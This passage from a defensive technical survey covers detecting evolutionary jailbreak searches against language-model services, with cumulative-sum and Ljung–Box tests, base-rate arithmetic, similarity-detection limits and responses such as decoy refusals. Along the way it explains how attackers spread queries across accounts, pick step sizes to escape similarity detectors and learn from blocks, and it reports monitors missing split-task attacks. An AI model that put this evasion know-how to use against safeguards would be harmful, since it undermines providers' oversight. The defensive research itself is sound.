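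The third estimate is how close a prompt comes to passing the filter. The provider knows the filter's exact score even if users see only "blocked" or "accepted", so it can notice improvement before any prompt gets through. This works only if the score tracks what the attacker is selecting for. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports in its subtitle that harmfulness scores taken from inside a model "anti-rank" successful jailbreaks, meaning that successful prompts tend to score lower. A provider that waited for such a score to rise could miss the attacker's progress.

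Refusals become less frequent and filter scores improve when an attack makes progress, but also when a user asks for something less harmful. The content of the replies helps distinguish the two, because an attacker who is making progress gets more harmful answers, while an honest user gets harmless ones. The provider should also record which version of each classifier produced each score, since an update during a campaign could look like progress.

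### Measures of tempo

The simplest measure of speed is queries per hour, but it hides the pauses between generations of a genetic search. The test attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, works in rounds of ten prompts.

Suppose such a program sends ten prompts 0.3 seconds apart and then takes 90 seconds to prepare the next ten. It sends about 388 queries per hour. The average gap between queries is 9.3 seconds, but the median gap is only 0.3 seconds. Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean measures this unevenness:

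$$c=\frac{\text{standard deviation of gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}.$$

Evenly spaced queries give $c=0$, and queries that arrive independently at random give about 1. This program's queries give 2.9 because they come in bursts.

The size of the bursts suggests how many new prompts each generation contains, and their number suggests how many generations have passed. The website's operator could infer from the umbrella trader's bursts of 8, 4, 4 and 4 advertisements that half the population probably survives each round.

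These figures should describe the whole family, because an attacker can spread a burst over several accounts. If ten accounts each send one prompt per generation, each account shows one query every 93 seconds and no bursts. Some attacks have no bursts even when run from a single account. An attack that rewrites one prompt after each reply sends its queries one at a time, and a finished template may need only one query. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) contrasts an attack optimised over 500 steps with one that transforms the prompt once. Ordinary batch jobs also routinely produce bursts.

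A more specific sign of selection is the share of new prompts that descend from recent successes. In the third generation of the umbrella example, the filter accepted the new advertisements C3 and C4 and rejected C1 and C2. All four children in the fourth generation descend only from C3 and C4.

The website has to infer these parents, which weakens the evidence. If it links each child only to its most similar predecessor, two of the four links go to accepted advertisements and two to rejected ones, which could also happen without selection. If it adds a second link to allow for crossover, all four children link to C3 or C4, and two also link to C1 or C2. The comparison has to be with recent failures rather than the whole family, because anyone who edits a prompt usually starts from a recent version.

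### Adding up small gains

The umbrella website can track the trader's progress through its own filter scores. The filter blocks anything that scores 1.0 or higher, so lower scores are better for the trader.

| Generation | Mean score, whole population | Mean score, new advertisements | Best score so far | New advertisements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 |
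| 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0 of 4 |

The website receives only the new advertisements, because the trader doesn't resend the ones already scored. The mean score of the new ones still falls in every generation. But in practice, the website may not be able to identify where one generation ends and the next begins, and the best score can be low because of one lucky variant, even without selection.

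The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids both problems by adding up evidence query by query. Let $s_t$ be the filter score of query $t$ and $b$ a baseline, such as the average score of the family's first members. The running total is

$$G_t=\max\bigl(0,\;G_{t-1}+(b-s_t)-k\bigr),\qquad G_0=0,$$

and the test raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted every time, so that small random improvements don't accumulate. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of failures doesn't build up credit that would hide a later improvement.

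Adding up the differences between each child's score and its parent's could miss a search that is doing well, because the average child in ToxSearch scored worse than its parents. Comparing scores with a fixed baseline avoids this problem, although the average of all new prompts can still lag behind the best ones.

In the trader's case, clustering identified a family of fourteen advertisements that begins with A1, A2 and A3. Their average score is 1.3, so $b=1.3$. Let $k=0.1$ and $h=1.0$. B1 scores 1.1, which adds $1.3-1.1-0.1=0.1$. B2 scores 1.6 and resets the total to zero. The next three advertisements add 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. C3 then adds 0.5, bringing the total to 1.0 and raising the alarm.

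C3 is also the first advertisement that the filter accepts, so the website could stop it only by running the test before publication. With a threshold of 0.5, the test would raise the alarm one advertisement earlier, at C2, while the filter was still blocking everything.

### A customer who rewords a question

The same website lets customers post questions and checks them with the same filter. A customer wants to know whether a promised gift comes with an umbrella. The filter blocks the question, and she rewords it five times. Her original question scores 1.2, which becomes her baseline, and $k$ is again 0.1. The table starts with her first rewording.

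| Query after baseline | Trader's score | Trader's total | Customer's rewording | Customer's score | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (B1) | 0.1 | Is the free gift guaranteed when I buy an umbrella? | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 (B2) | 0 | Is the free gift guaranteed with a sale umbrella? | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 (B3) | 0.2 | Will I get the free gift if I buy a sale umbrella now? | 1.3 | 0 |
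| 4 | 1.1 (C1) | 0.3 | Will I get the free gift if I buy a sale umbrella? | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 (C2) | 0.5 | Does a sale umbrella come with the free gift? | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 (C3) | 1.0 | | | |
| 7 | 0.7 (C4) | 1.5 | | | |
| 8 | 0.6 (D1) | 2.1 | | | |
| 9 | 0.8 (D2) | 2.5 | | | |
| 10 | 0.3 (D3) | 3.4 | | | |
| 11 | 0.9 (D4) | 3.7 | | | |

After five queries, both totals are 0.5, so the website can't yet tell the customer from the trader. A threshold low enough to catch the trader before his first success would catch the customer too. With a threshold of 1.0, only the trader triggers an alarm, because he keeps going after an advertisement gets through, while the customer stops once she has posted her question.

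That difference holds only if she has no more questions. If she posts two more that also score 0.7, her total rises to 0.9 and then 1.3, and she triggers an alarm without having improved anything since her fifth rewording. The test detects a lasting change from the baseline, whether or not the scores are still improving, so a user who keeps using wording that works will eventually exceed almost any threshold.

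The other signals help more at this stage. A customer types one question at a time and usually edits her latest attempt, whereas the trader's advertisements arrive in bursts and may combine two separate lines of text. These signals would not distinguish him from a company that runs a harmless automated optimiser.

### Using the order of a classifier's scores

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested a related idea on image classifiers. Blacklight and similar defences flag sequences of near-identical pictures, so they also flag harmless stills from a security camera. Lee and colleagues reasoned that an attacker chooses each picture based on earlier results, so the classifier's scores during an attack should depend on one another. The scores of similar but harmless pictures should vary without such a pattern.

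Their detector first groups similar pictures, using fingerprints with some random rounding to make evasion harder. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class predicted for the first picture and records the classifier's probability for that class on every picture in the group, in order of arrival. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly scores correlate with earlier ones:

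$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\rho_j^2}{n-j}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between scores $j$ places apart. The detector flags the group if the probability of a $Q$ at least this large would be below 0.025 if the scores were independent.

Lee and colleagues used two standard picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and five attacks. In one experiment, they tested 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless sequences for each collection, each 50 pictures long. The harmless sequences consisted of random pictures, one picture with random noise added, or successive camera stills. The detector flagged every attack sequence and no harmless ones. Blacklight with its default settings also flagged every attack sequence, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 97 of the 100 noise sequences and all 100 camera sequences.

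They also hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 harmless pictures. In this test, they report an average true-positive rate of 1.00 on both collections and average false-positive rates of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, with 0.09 for one attack. Detection took an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The definitions of these rates are confusing because the paper describes both as shares of the flagged queries. They would then have to add up to 1, but the ImageNet averages don't. The results for whole sequences are easier to interpret.

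None of the experiments used prompts for a language model. They also lacked the most important harmless case for prompts, a person who reacts to each reply. Unlike a camera sending pictures to a classifier, a user who rewords a refused question bases her next input on the last answer, so her scores may depend on one another just as an attacker's do.

The test also needs a fairly long record, which a short search like REPRO's may not leave. In the umbrella family, comparing only neighbouring scores ($m=1$) gives a correlation of about 0.50 and a $Q$ of about 4.3, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is above the 2.5% limit, and the family's fourteen advertisements are one short of the minimum length.

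Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) points out that a test designed to be run once, at a fixed time, may become invalid if a defender checks it after every step and stops once the evidence looks sufficient. A detector that reruns the Ljung–Box test whenever a group grows can therefore exceed the nominal 2.5% false-alarm rate. The cumulative-sum test allows continuous checking, but the defender still has to set its threshold using long stretches of harmless traffic.

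### When the harm scores don't rise

Cumulative sums failed badly in one test on language models. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences that inspect a model's input, including a framework for monitoring a conversation turn by turn. The framework's designers had not specified how to combine evidence from different turns, so Pratap and colleagues added a cumulative sum.

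For each turn, they took the harm score $z_t$ from a classifier and calculated

$$\ell_t=\log\frac{P(z_t\mid\text{harmful})}{P(z_t\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

The number $\ell_t$ is positive when the score is more typical of harmful turns and negative when it is more typical of harmless ones. The monitor keeps a running total of these numbers, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. In theory, this rule detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that $\ell_t$ is negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins.

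The attack split a harmful request into four turns that each looked innocent. It did not adapt to the monitor or evolve variants. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 conversations, 1,000 on each of six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, a recall of 12.11%. It also raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, a false-positive rate of 15.1%.

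Pratap and colleagues count a conversation as clean if it did not end in a jailbreak, so an alarm about a real attack that the model refused counts as false. The 15.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users would trigger the monitor. Even so, the alarms were almost no help in predicting which attacks would succeed. The attack worked in 42.1% of all conversations but in only 36.9% of those with an alarm.

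The cumulative sum failed because each request was polite and scored in the harmless range, which left little to add up. The harmful purpose was clear only from the turns taken together, and by then the model had often answered. The monitor also had only four turns to collect evidence. Pratap and colleagues pooled results from a keyword scorer and a language-model scorer, so the figures don't show whether one did much better than the other.

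The monitor by Brown and colleagues caught split tasks within a single conversation far more often. One likely reason is that its language model reads the whole conversation instead of adding up separate judgments of polite requests. The two teams also used different tasks and models, so the comparison isn't exact.

A cumulative sum can work when scores do rise during the attack. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Its system derives a risk score from the model's hidden states and adds up how far the score exceeds the average for harmless conversations. When the total is high but not conclusive, the system also simulates how the conversation might continue. On XGuard-Train, a dataset of conversations about five turns long, it caught 88.7% of attacks and falsely flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations.

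| Version tested by Yan and colleagues | Recall | False-positive rate per harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without the cumulative sum | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% |

The cumulative sum reduced false alarms but missed some attacks the system would otherwise have caught. The last row is probably the best guide to how well the sum works without the simulations, and its results are considerably weaker than the full system's.

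An evolutionary search differs from both kinds of attack because it works only if its prompts improve by the attacker's own measure. A split task, for example, can succeed at the first attempt, with no failures to improve on. During an evolutionary search, the defender's score may still stay flat if it measures something else, such as the politeness of the prompts. The audit is therefore mainly a warning about the choice of score, and only secondarily about cumulative sums.

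### Little direct evidence on fitness gain

The published measure closest to fitness gain is the "compliance gradient" of Mishra and colleagues. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the refusals in a conversation's most recent replies (six by default), with the sign reversed so that a falling refusal rate gives a positive number. For this to work, an implementer has to code a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0. The paper first describes the opposite coding, which would make a successful attack lower the score.

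On the umbrella website, this measure can't separate the trader from the customer. The filter blocked the customer's first five questions and accepted the sixth. It also blocked the trader's first five advertisements after the baseline and accepted the sixth, so the slope is $-0.14$ refusals per query for both.

The experiments by Mishra and colleagues give mixed evidence on the compliance gradient. They mostly used artificial eight-turn conversations, in which a user might gradually coax the model into complying. A simple combination of the gradient with two other signals ranked an attack above a harmless conversation 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and removing the gradient did not change that figure. But on a larger and more varied set, the best combination the researchers found gave the gradient 95% of the weight and reached 78%.

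*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) is closer to evolving prompts in another respect, because it covers attackers who repeatedly paraphrase a request for the system prompt. Its detector, AdvGuard, links similar queries and passes unusually large, dense groups to a second classifier. But size and density don't measure progress, so a family that has failed a thousand times could look the same as one that is about to succeed.

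No published study appears to have directly tested fitness gain as a way to detect evolving prompts. A convincing test would need ordered scores from real searches and scores from ordinary users who reworded a refused question until the model answered.

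## Setting alarms that ordinary users do not trip

A language model service receives far more repetitive traffic from ordinary customers than from attackers. An alarm that reacts to repetition will therefore flag mostly customers, unless the provider designs it to account for customers' habits.

### Harmless traffic that resembles a campaign

WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through free web applications, gives some idea of how common repetition is. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes how researchers cleaned this collection. They first removed about 330,000 duplicates from 3.2 million conversations. Later, a filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences removed 76% of the remaining English conversations (768,835 of 1,016,665).

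In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) traced huge jumps in WildChat's daily traffic to prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation and picking out the names in a text. After comparing WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, they also concluded that heavy users and automated programs are unusually common in WildChat. The 76% is therefore probably too high for a consumer chatbot, but a service that sells access to software developers may come closer to it.

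This traffic also forms clusters. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) sorted prompts from 100,000 conversations into 20 topics and found that some clusters contained many prompts from one template, possibly sent by scripts. *WildVis* (2024) shows a separate cluster of chemistry questions in the same collection, which might well trigger a monitor for dangerous chemistry, and a cluster in WildChat of requests for help writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

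Other harmless users also produce families of related prompts. Software companies rerun the same test prompts whenever they change their code, and students in a class may paste in the same exercise on the same evening and reword it until the answer makes sense. Security firms also run real attacks with the provider's permission.

| Traffic | Similar prompts | Machine speed | Falling refusals | What usually sets it apart |
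|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company template | Yes | Yes | No | The template stays fixed |
| Test suite | Yes | Yes | Rarely | The same prompts return in every run |
| Students with one exercise | Yes | No | Sometimes | Many people with a few attempts each, harmless answers |
| Prompt optimiser | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Few refusals, harmless answers |
| Authorised security test | Yes | Yes | Yes | The provider's record of the permission |

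### Prompt optimisers

Prompt optimisers are the closest harmless match to attackers because they run the same search. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with ten prompts for a task such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In each round, a language model creates ten more by crossover and mutation, and the program tests the new prompts on examples with known answers and keeps the best ten of the twenty. The best and average scores rise over the rounds. On seven classification tasks, the genetic version reached an average accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 71.1% for instructions written by people.

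With a population of $N$, $T$ rounds and $|D|$ test examples, EvoPrompt makes

$$N\,T\,(1+|D|)$$

calls to language models. For ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 examples, that is 20,100 calls, of which 100 write new prompts and 20,000 test them. LLM-Virus also evolves ten templates for ten generations, but its search needs only about 1,000 test queries. A provider that ranked families by size would investigate the film reviews first.

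*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single version of each prompt. A language model reads a record of what went wrong in a few trials and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The program keeps the new version only if it scores higher than its parent on a small batch of examples. It also records each version's ancestry, so its log contains the family tree that a defender has to infer. With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA had a budget of between 1,839 and 7,051 trial runs per task. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score over six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2.

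Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the reward inverted, so that it searched for instructions that make a model fail. It found one that reduced accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The instruction was not a jailbreak, but the experiment shows that an attacker would need to change very little of the program.

Some optimisers spread their traffic as an attacker might. Chouayfati, Herbster and colleagues (2025) built *GenDLN*, a genetic optimiser for teams that rely on the free tiers of commercial services, and used it to find prompts that recognise unfair clauses in terms of service. Testing in parallel and in batches raised its speed from about 18 candidates an hour to about 300. It ran on eight processor cores, each with its own API key, the credential that identifies a customer's program. A monitor that treated each key as a separate account would record eight accounts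 working through one family of prompts, at a combined rate of about five new candidates a minute. GenDLN also keeps its request rate below the provider's limit, so a simple rate limit wouldn't flag it.

All three optimisers produce similar variants, test them quickly and improve their scores, but these are the developer's own scores, such as the share of reviews classified correctly. The provider should see harmless replies and few refusals throughout. An alarm for evolving attacks should therefore also require some sign that the prompts are meant to get past a safeguard, such as repeated refusals early in the family or increasingly harmful replies.

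A company that optimises a prompt for detecting hate speech is harder to distinguish from an attacker. Its test examples are offensive, the model may refuse some, and refusals may fall as the prompt improves. The replies still differ, because the company wants a label for each message, while an attacker wants the harmful text. In an authorised security test, even the replies look like those in an attack, so the provider has to know about the test in advance.

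### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Attackers are rare, so even a small error rate among ordinary users can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and an alarm that catches 90% of the attackers. If the alarm also flags more than 90 of the 999,900 ordinary accounts, or about 0.009% of them, most of its alarms will be false.

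| False-positive rate per account | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If a share $\pi$ of accounts are attackers, the recall is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then the last column is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Perfect recall would add only ten true alarms in this example, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures jailbreak detection at false-positive rates as low as 0.1% of prompts for the same reason. A 0.1% rate applied to accounts would still leave eleven false alarms for every true one.

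Published figures can overstate how precise a detector would be in real use, because attacks make up a much larger share of test collections than of real traffic. The detector in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations, often because of role-play, creative writing or talk about what AI can do. Attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations, and the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were real, was 81.5%. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 0.75%.

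The monitor by Brown and colleagues wrongly refused something in 1.47% of benign conversations at the setting where it caught 65.8% of campaigns. With a million benign conversations and 100 campaigns, it would interrupt about 14,700 conversations and catch about 66 campaigns, or roughly 220 interruptions per campaign caught. These figures assume the rates from simulated traffic would hold at this much larger scale.

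As with TwinGate's rate per request, the risk adds up for frequent users. If errors were independent, a customer with 20 conversations a month would have about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Real errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as programmers who work on security, so fewer customers would be wrongly refused, but some would be refused often. For the same reason, a rate per account needs a stated period. A rate of 0.01% per day gives about 100 false alarms every day.

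### Checking that the rate is low enough

A provider needs a lot of harmless traffic to confirm such a low rate. If none of $n$ harmless accounts sets off the alarm, the true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless accounts with no false alarms. In the example above, 30,000 accounts chosen at random would include about three attackers, so someone has to investigate each alarm before counting it as false.

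The sample also has to include enough harmless traffic that resembles an attack. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% on general conversations, but 6.6% (five of 76, with a confidence interval of 2.8% to 14.5%) on harmless conversations written to resemble the start of a scam. The detector flagged none of nine harmless messages from recruiters, but with so few messages the true rate could still be over 25%. An equivalent test set for evolving prompts would include optimisers, test suites and people who reword refused questions, with a separate false-positive rate for each group.

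### Combining the signals

A provider can lower the error rate by combining weak signals. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a signal $E$ appears among attackers ($A$) and among ordinary users ($\bar A$). It updates the odds that an account belongs to an attacker:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\bar A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\bar A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid\bar A)}.$$

An alarm with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, the odds that a given account is an attacker's are about 1 to 10,000 before any evidence, and an alarm raises them to about 90 to 10,000.

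Suppose the provider watches for three signals, with invented frequencies. Families of variants and bursts of queries each appear in 80% of attackers' accounts and 2% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 40. Falling refusals appear in 60% of attackers' accounts and 1% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 60. Multiplying the three ratios gives 96,000, which would raise the odds to almost 10 to 1 in favour of an attack.

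That multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among attackers and, separately, among ordinary users. They aren't, because automated programs produce both families and bursts. The table shows what the provider might find if it counted the accounts directly.

| Signals present | Attackers (of 100) | Ordinary accounts (of about 1,000,000) | Ordinary accounts if signals were independent |
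|---|---|---|---|
| Family of variants | 80 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Family and bursts | 72 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Family, bursts and falling refusals | 50 | 100 | 4 |

The real odds that an account with all three signals belongs to an attacker are 50 to 100, so two out of three alarms would be false. The correct likelihood ratio is 5,000, and multiplying the separate ratios gave a figure about 19 times too high. Half of the ordinary accounts with a family also send bursts, so finding bursts as well as a family can at most double the odds.

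The correct calculation multiplies ratios that take the earlier signals into account:

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid\bar A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,A)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\bar A)}\times\frac{P(E_3\mid E_1,E_2,A)}{P(E_3\mid E_1,E_2,\bar A)}.$$

In the example, this is $40\times1.8\times69.4\approx5{,}000$. The total from a cumulative-sum test can enter the calculation in the same way, but if it adds up refusals, it shouldn't count as separate evidence from falling refusals.

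Another signal helps most if its errors have different causes from those of the signals already in use. Harmful-content scores may not meet this condition. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters misfire on words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in historical and medical discussions. The same words can cause refusals, so a history student might have many refused questions and high harm scores at once. Scoring the replies should reduce this overlap, since a factual answer to a history question contains little that would help an attacker.

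Counting combinations among ordinary accounts is fairly easy because there are so many accounts. The figures for attackers are much less certain, because a provider may know of only a few dozen confirmed campaigns, all of which its existing alarms caught.

### A cheap alarm followed by a careful review

Some evidence takes too long to collect for every account. Reading a whole family of prompts and replies takes a language model much longer than computing a similarity score, and it takes a person even longer. A two-stage system, such as the monitor by Brown and colleagues, therefore runs a fast alarm on all traffic and carefully reviews only what the alarm flags.

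Suppose the first-stage alarm has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on the same million accounts. It flags 95 attackers and about 10,000 ordinary users for review. If the review confirms 95% of those attackers and wrongly confirms 1% of those ordinary users, 90 attackers and 100 ordinary users remain. Each stage has a 1% false-positive rate alone, but together they reach the 0.01% rate in the bottom row of the base-rate table. At ten minutes per account, a person could check the remaining accounts in about 32 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for everything the first-stage alarm flagged.

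The review can't catch an attacker whom the first alarm missed, so the first threshold should favour recall. The review's error rate also has to hold for the ordinary users who reach it, all of whom resemble attackers. If that rate were 2.4 times as high for them, as it was for the scam detector, about 240 ordinary users would remain flagged instead of 100. The review should therefore rely on evidence that the first stage didn't use, such as what the replies contain and what the customer's application is for. A second model that looked at the same similarity scores would tend to repeat the first stage's mistakes.

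### A limit on detection by similarity

A provider could also reduce false alarms by requiring prompts to be more alike before it links them. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved upper limits on how many attack queries a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate.

They begin with a simplified model in which a query is a list of $d$ numbers. Each ordinary query lies near its own point on a grid of whole numbers. The detector rounds every number and flags a query that rounds to the same point as an earlier one. The attacker takes an ordinary query and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each number. If $\alpha^{fp}$ is the chance that an ordinary query rounds to the wrong point, the detection rate $\alpha^{det}$ satisfies

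$$\alpha^{det}\le 1-\Big(2-2\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)\Big)^{d}\,(1-\alpha^{fp}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With one number per query, $\beta=0.5$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 68.6% of attack queries. Doubling the noise lowers this limit to 38.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% lowers it only to 68.3%, so the size of the attacker's steps matters much more here than the false-positive rate.

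For longer queries, the published formula is correct but weaker than necessary. The term raised to the power $d$ is the chance that the noise changes the rounding of every number, but changing one is enough to escape. The chance of changing at least one is $1-(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta})-1)^d$. With ten numbers, $\beta=0.5$ and a 1% false-positive rate, substituting this expression lowers the limit from 99.999% to 3.2%.

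The general theorem drops the grid. It assumes a function $H$ that turns queries into features without distorting distances too much, so that for any two queries

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\|\le\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\le K_U\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

The detector flags a query if its features lie within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier query's. The false-positive rate $\alpha^{fp}$ is now the chance that two ordinary queries are that close, and $M_D$ is the average distance between two ordinary queries.

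The proof has two steps. If $\tau$ is large compared with the usual distance between ordinary queries, many of them will match by accident. Keeping the false-positive rate at $\alpha^{fp}$ therefore requires $\tau\le K_U M_D/(1-\alpha^{fp})$. And the detector can flag an attack query only if the added noise $\delta$ is no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Together these give

$$\alpha^{det}\le P\big(\|\delta\|\le R\big)=\frac{\gamma\big(\tfrac d2,\tfrac{R^2}{2\beta^2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac d2\big)},\qquad R=\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M_D}{1-\alpha^{fp}},$$

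where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its lower incomplete version. In words, the limit on detection falls when the provider allows fewer false alarms, when ordinary queries lie closer together, or when the attacker takes larger steps.

The theorem sets a ceiling but doesn't guarantee that any detector will reach it. If the attacker's steps are much shorter than the distances between ordinary queries, the ceiling is close to 100% and rules out very little. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% shrinks $R$ by only about 1%, so a provider can't use the formula to estimate how much recall it would lose.

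Hooda and colleagues therefore measured the trade-off between detection and false positives on up to a million pictures, using the features from two image defences, one of them Blacklight. Every increase in detection came with more false positives. The trade-off got worse for the defender when the attacker took larger steps, but larger steps also made the attack less efficient because they gave the attacker a less accurate estimate of how to change the picture.

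Prompts don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. A writer can't add normally distributed noise to words. An embedding model that cuts off long texts can also give two different prompts identical features, which makes $K_L$ zero and the limit meaningless. In addition, the theorem's false-positive rate applies only to a single pair of queries, while a monitor compares each prompt with a whole history.

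The trade-off probably runs in the same direction for text, which seems to be the harder case. Shared templates bring ordinary prompts closer together, which lowers $M_D$, and a complete rewording corresponds to a large $\beta$. ToxSearch's more ambitious rewriting method produced many unusable prompts, which suggests that large steps have drawbacks for the attacker here too.

The theorem limits only detection by similarity, so a provider can keep the similarity threshold loose enough to gather most of a family. It can then use refusals, the content of the replies and the careful review to keep ordinary users from triggering the final alarm.

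## What to do once a family is found

Once the review confirms that a family is suspicious, any response the provider chooses can harm innocent customers, and most responses also give the attacker information. The attacker's program uses every visible change in the service as feedback, so a refusal or a ban can help its search.

### From closer review to suspension

The mildest response is to send each new prompt in the family to a slower and more careful check. An innocent user loses a little time, and some privacy if a person reads the prompts. The attacker may not notice the check, though a delay on only the suspected prompts could reveal it.

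The provider can also slow down the whole family. At one answer a minute, the 1,000 search queries of LLM-Virus would take almost 17 hours, but REPRO's median of 24 queries would take less than half an hour. EvoPrompt, the harmless optimiser, would need two weeks for its 20,000 test queries. A speed limit can therefore hurt an innocent developer much more than an attacker, although someone who types five versions of a question would barely notice it. The slowdown reveals that the provider has noticed the family, but not which variants are better, as long as it affects them all equally.

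A stronger response is to refuse every prompt that resembles the family. All variants then get the same score, so the search has nothing to select on. This is worth doing even after the search has finished, because an attack like LLM-Virus sends most of its queries at that stage. A mistake also does more harm, however. If the family turns out to be a company's standard template, the company's product stops working. The attacker also sees prompts that used to work fail all at once, and can learn from the next variant that succeeds roughly how different a prompt has to be to escape the block.

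A suspension stops all of a customer's work, including work that nobody suspected. Even an accurate alarm can flag as many innocent customers as attackers. Automatic suspension would lock out both, and the attackers could return with new accounts. An immediate suspension also shows the attacker which query crossed the threshold. The provider can hide this by suspending accounts in groups later, but it must block harmful answers some other way in the meantime. There is little evidence on how often slowdowns or suspensions hurt honest customers, because researchers have studied filters far more. A sensible provider would have a person check each case before suspending an account and offer a quick appeal.

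The last option is to update the filter. This affects every customer, including those whose prompts never resembled the family, but it can also stop attackers whom the provider hasn't noticed yet.

### Refusals that give nothing away

A provider can make refusals less informative by keeping the wording and response time the same, whichever safeguard blocked the prompt and however close the prompt came to passing. The attacker then can't tell which failed prompts came closest. Honest users also learn less, so a nurse who asks about overdoses can't tell whether to reword the question or give up. Uniform refusals also don't prevent a search once some variants succeed, because a yes-or-no result is then enough to guide it, as LLM-Virus showed.

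Another approach is to give the attacker false feedback. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), Zhao, Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help iterative attacks to improve their prompts. Their system, ProAct, replaces refusals with decoys that look like harmful answers. Let $S_j(r)$ be 1 if the attacker's judge considers reply $r$ harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $S_g(r)$ be 1 if the reply really is harmful. ProAct looks for replies with

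$$S_j(r)\,\bigl(1-S_g(r)\bigr)=1.$$

When the target model refuses, one language model summarises the request and another writes a decoy from the summary. Working from a summary makes the decoy less likely to contain real harmful content. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge and sends the decoy back for revision until it looks convincing or the budget runs out. Some decoys are strings of Morse code or other encodings that seem to hide instructions but contain nothing dangerous.

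Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with four automated attacks, six target models and four sets of harmful requests. ProAct lowered the average attack success rate by 61 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B but only 11 for GPT-5 mini, which was already harder to attack. On HarmBench, the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 9% for GPT-OSS 20B but only from 99% to 64% for Qwen2.5 32B.

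None of the four attacks was a genetic search like AutoDAN, but decoys should disrupt that kind of search too. Refused prompts would get top scores, so the program would stop early or breed from the wrong prompts. However, an attacker who suspects decoys can check apparent successes more carefully.

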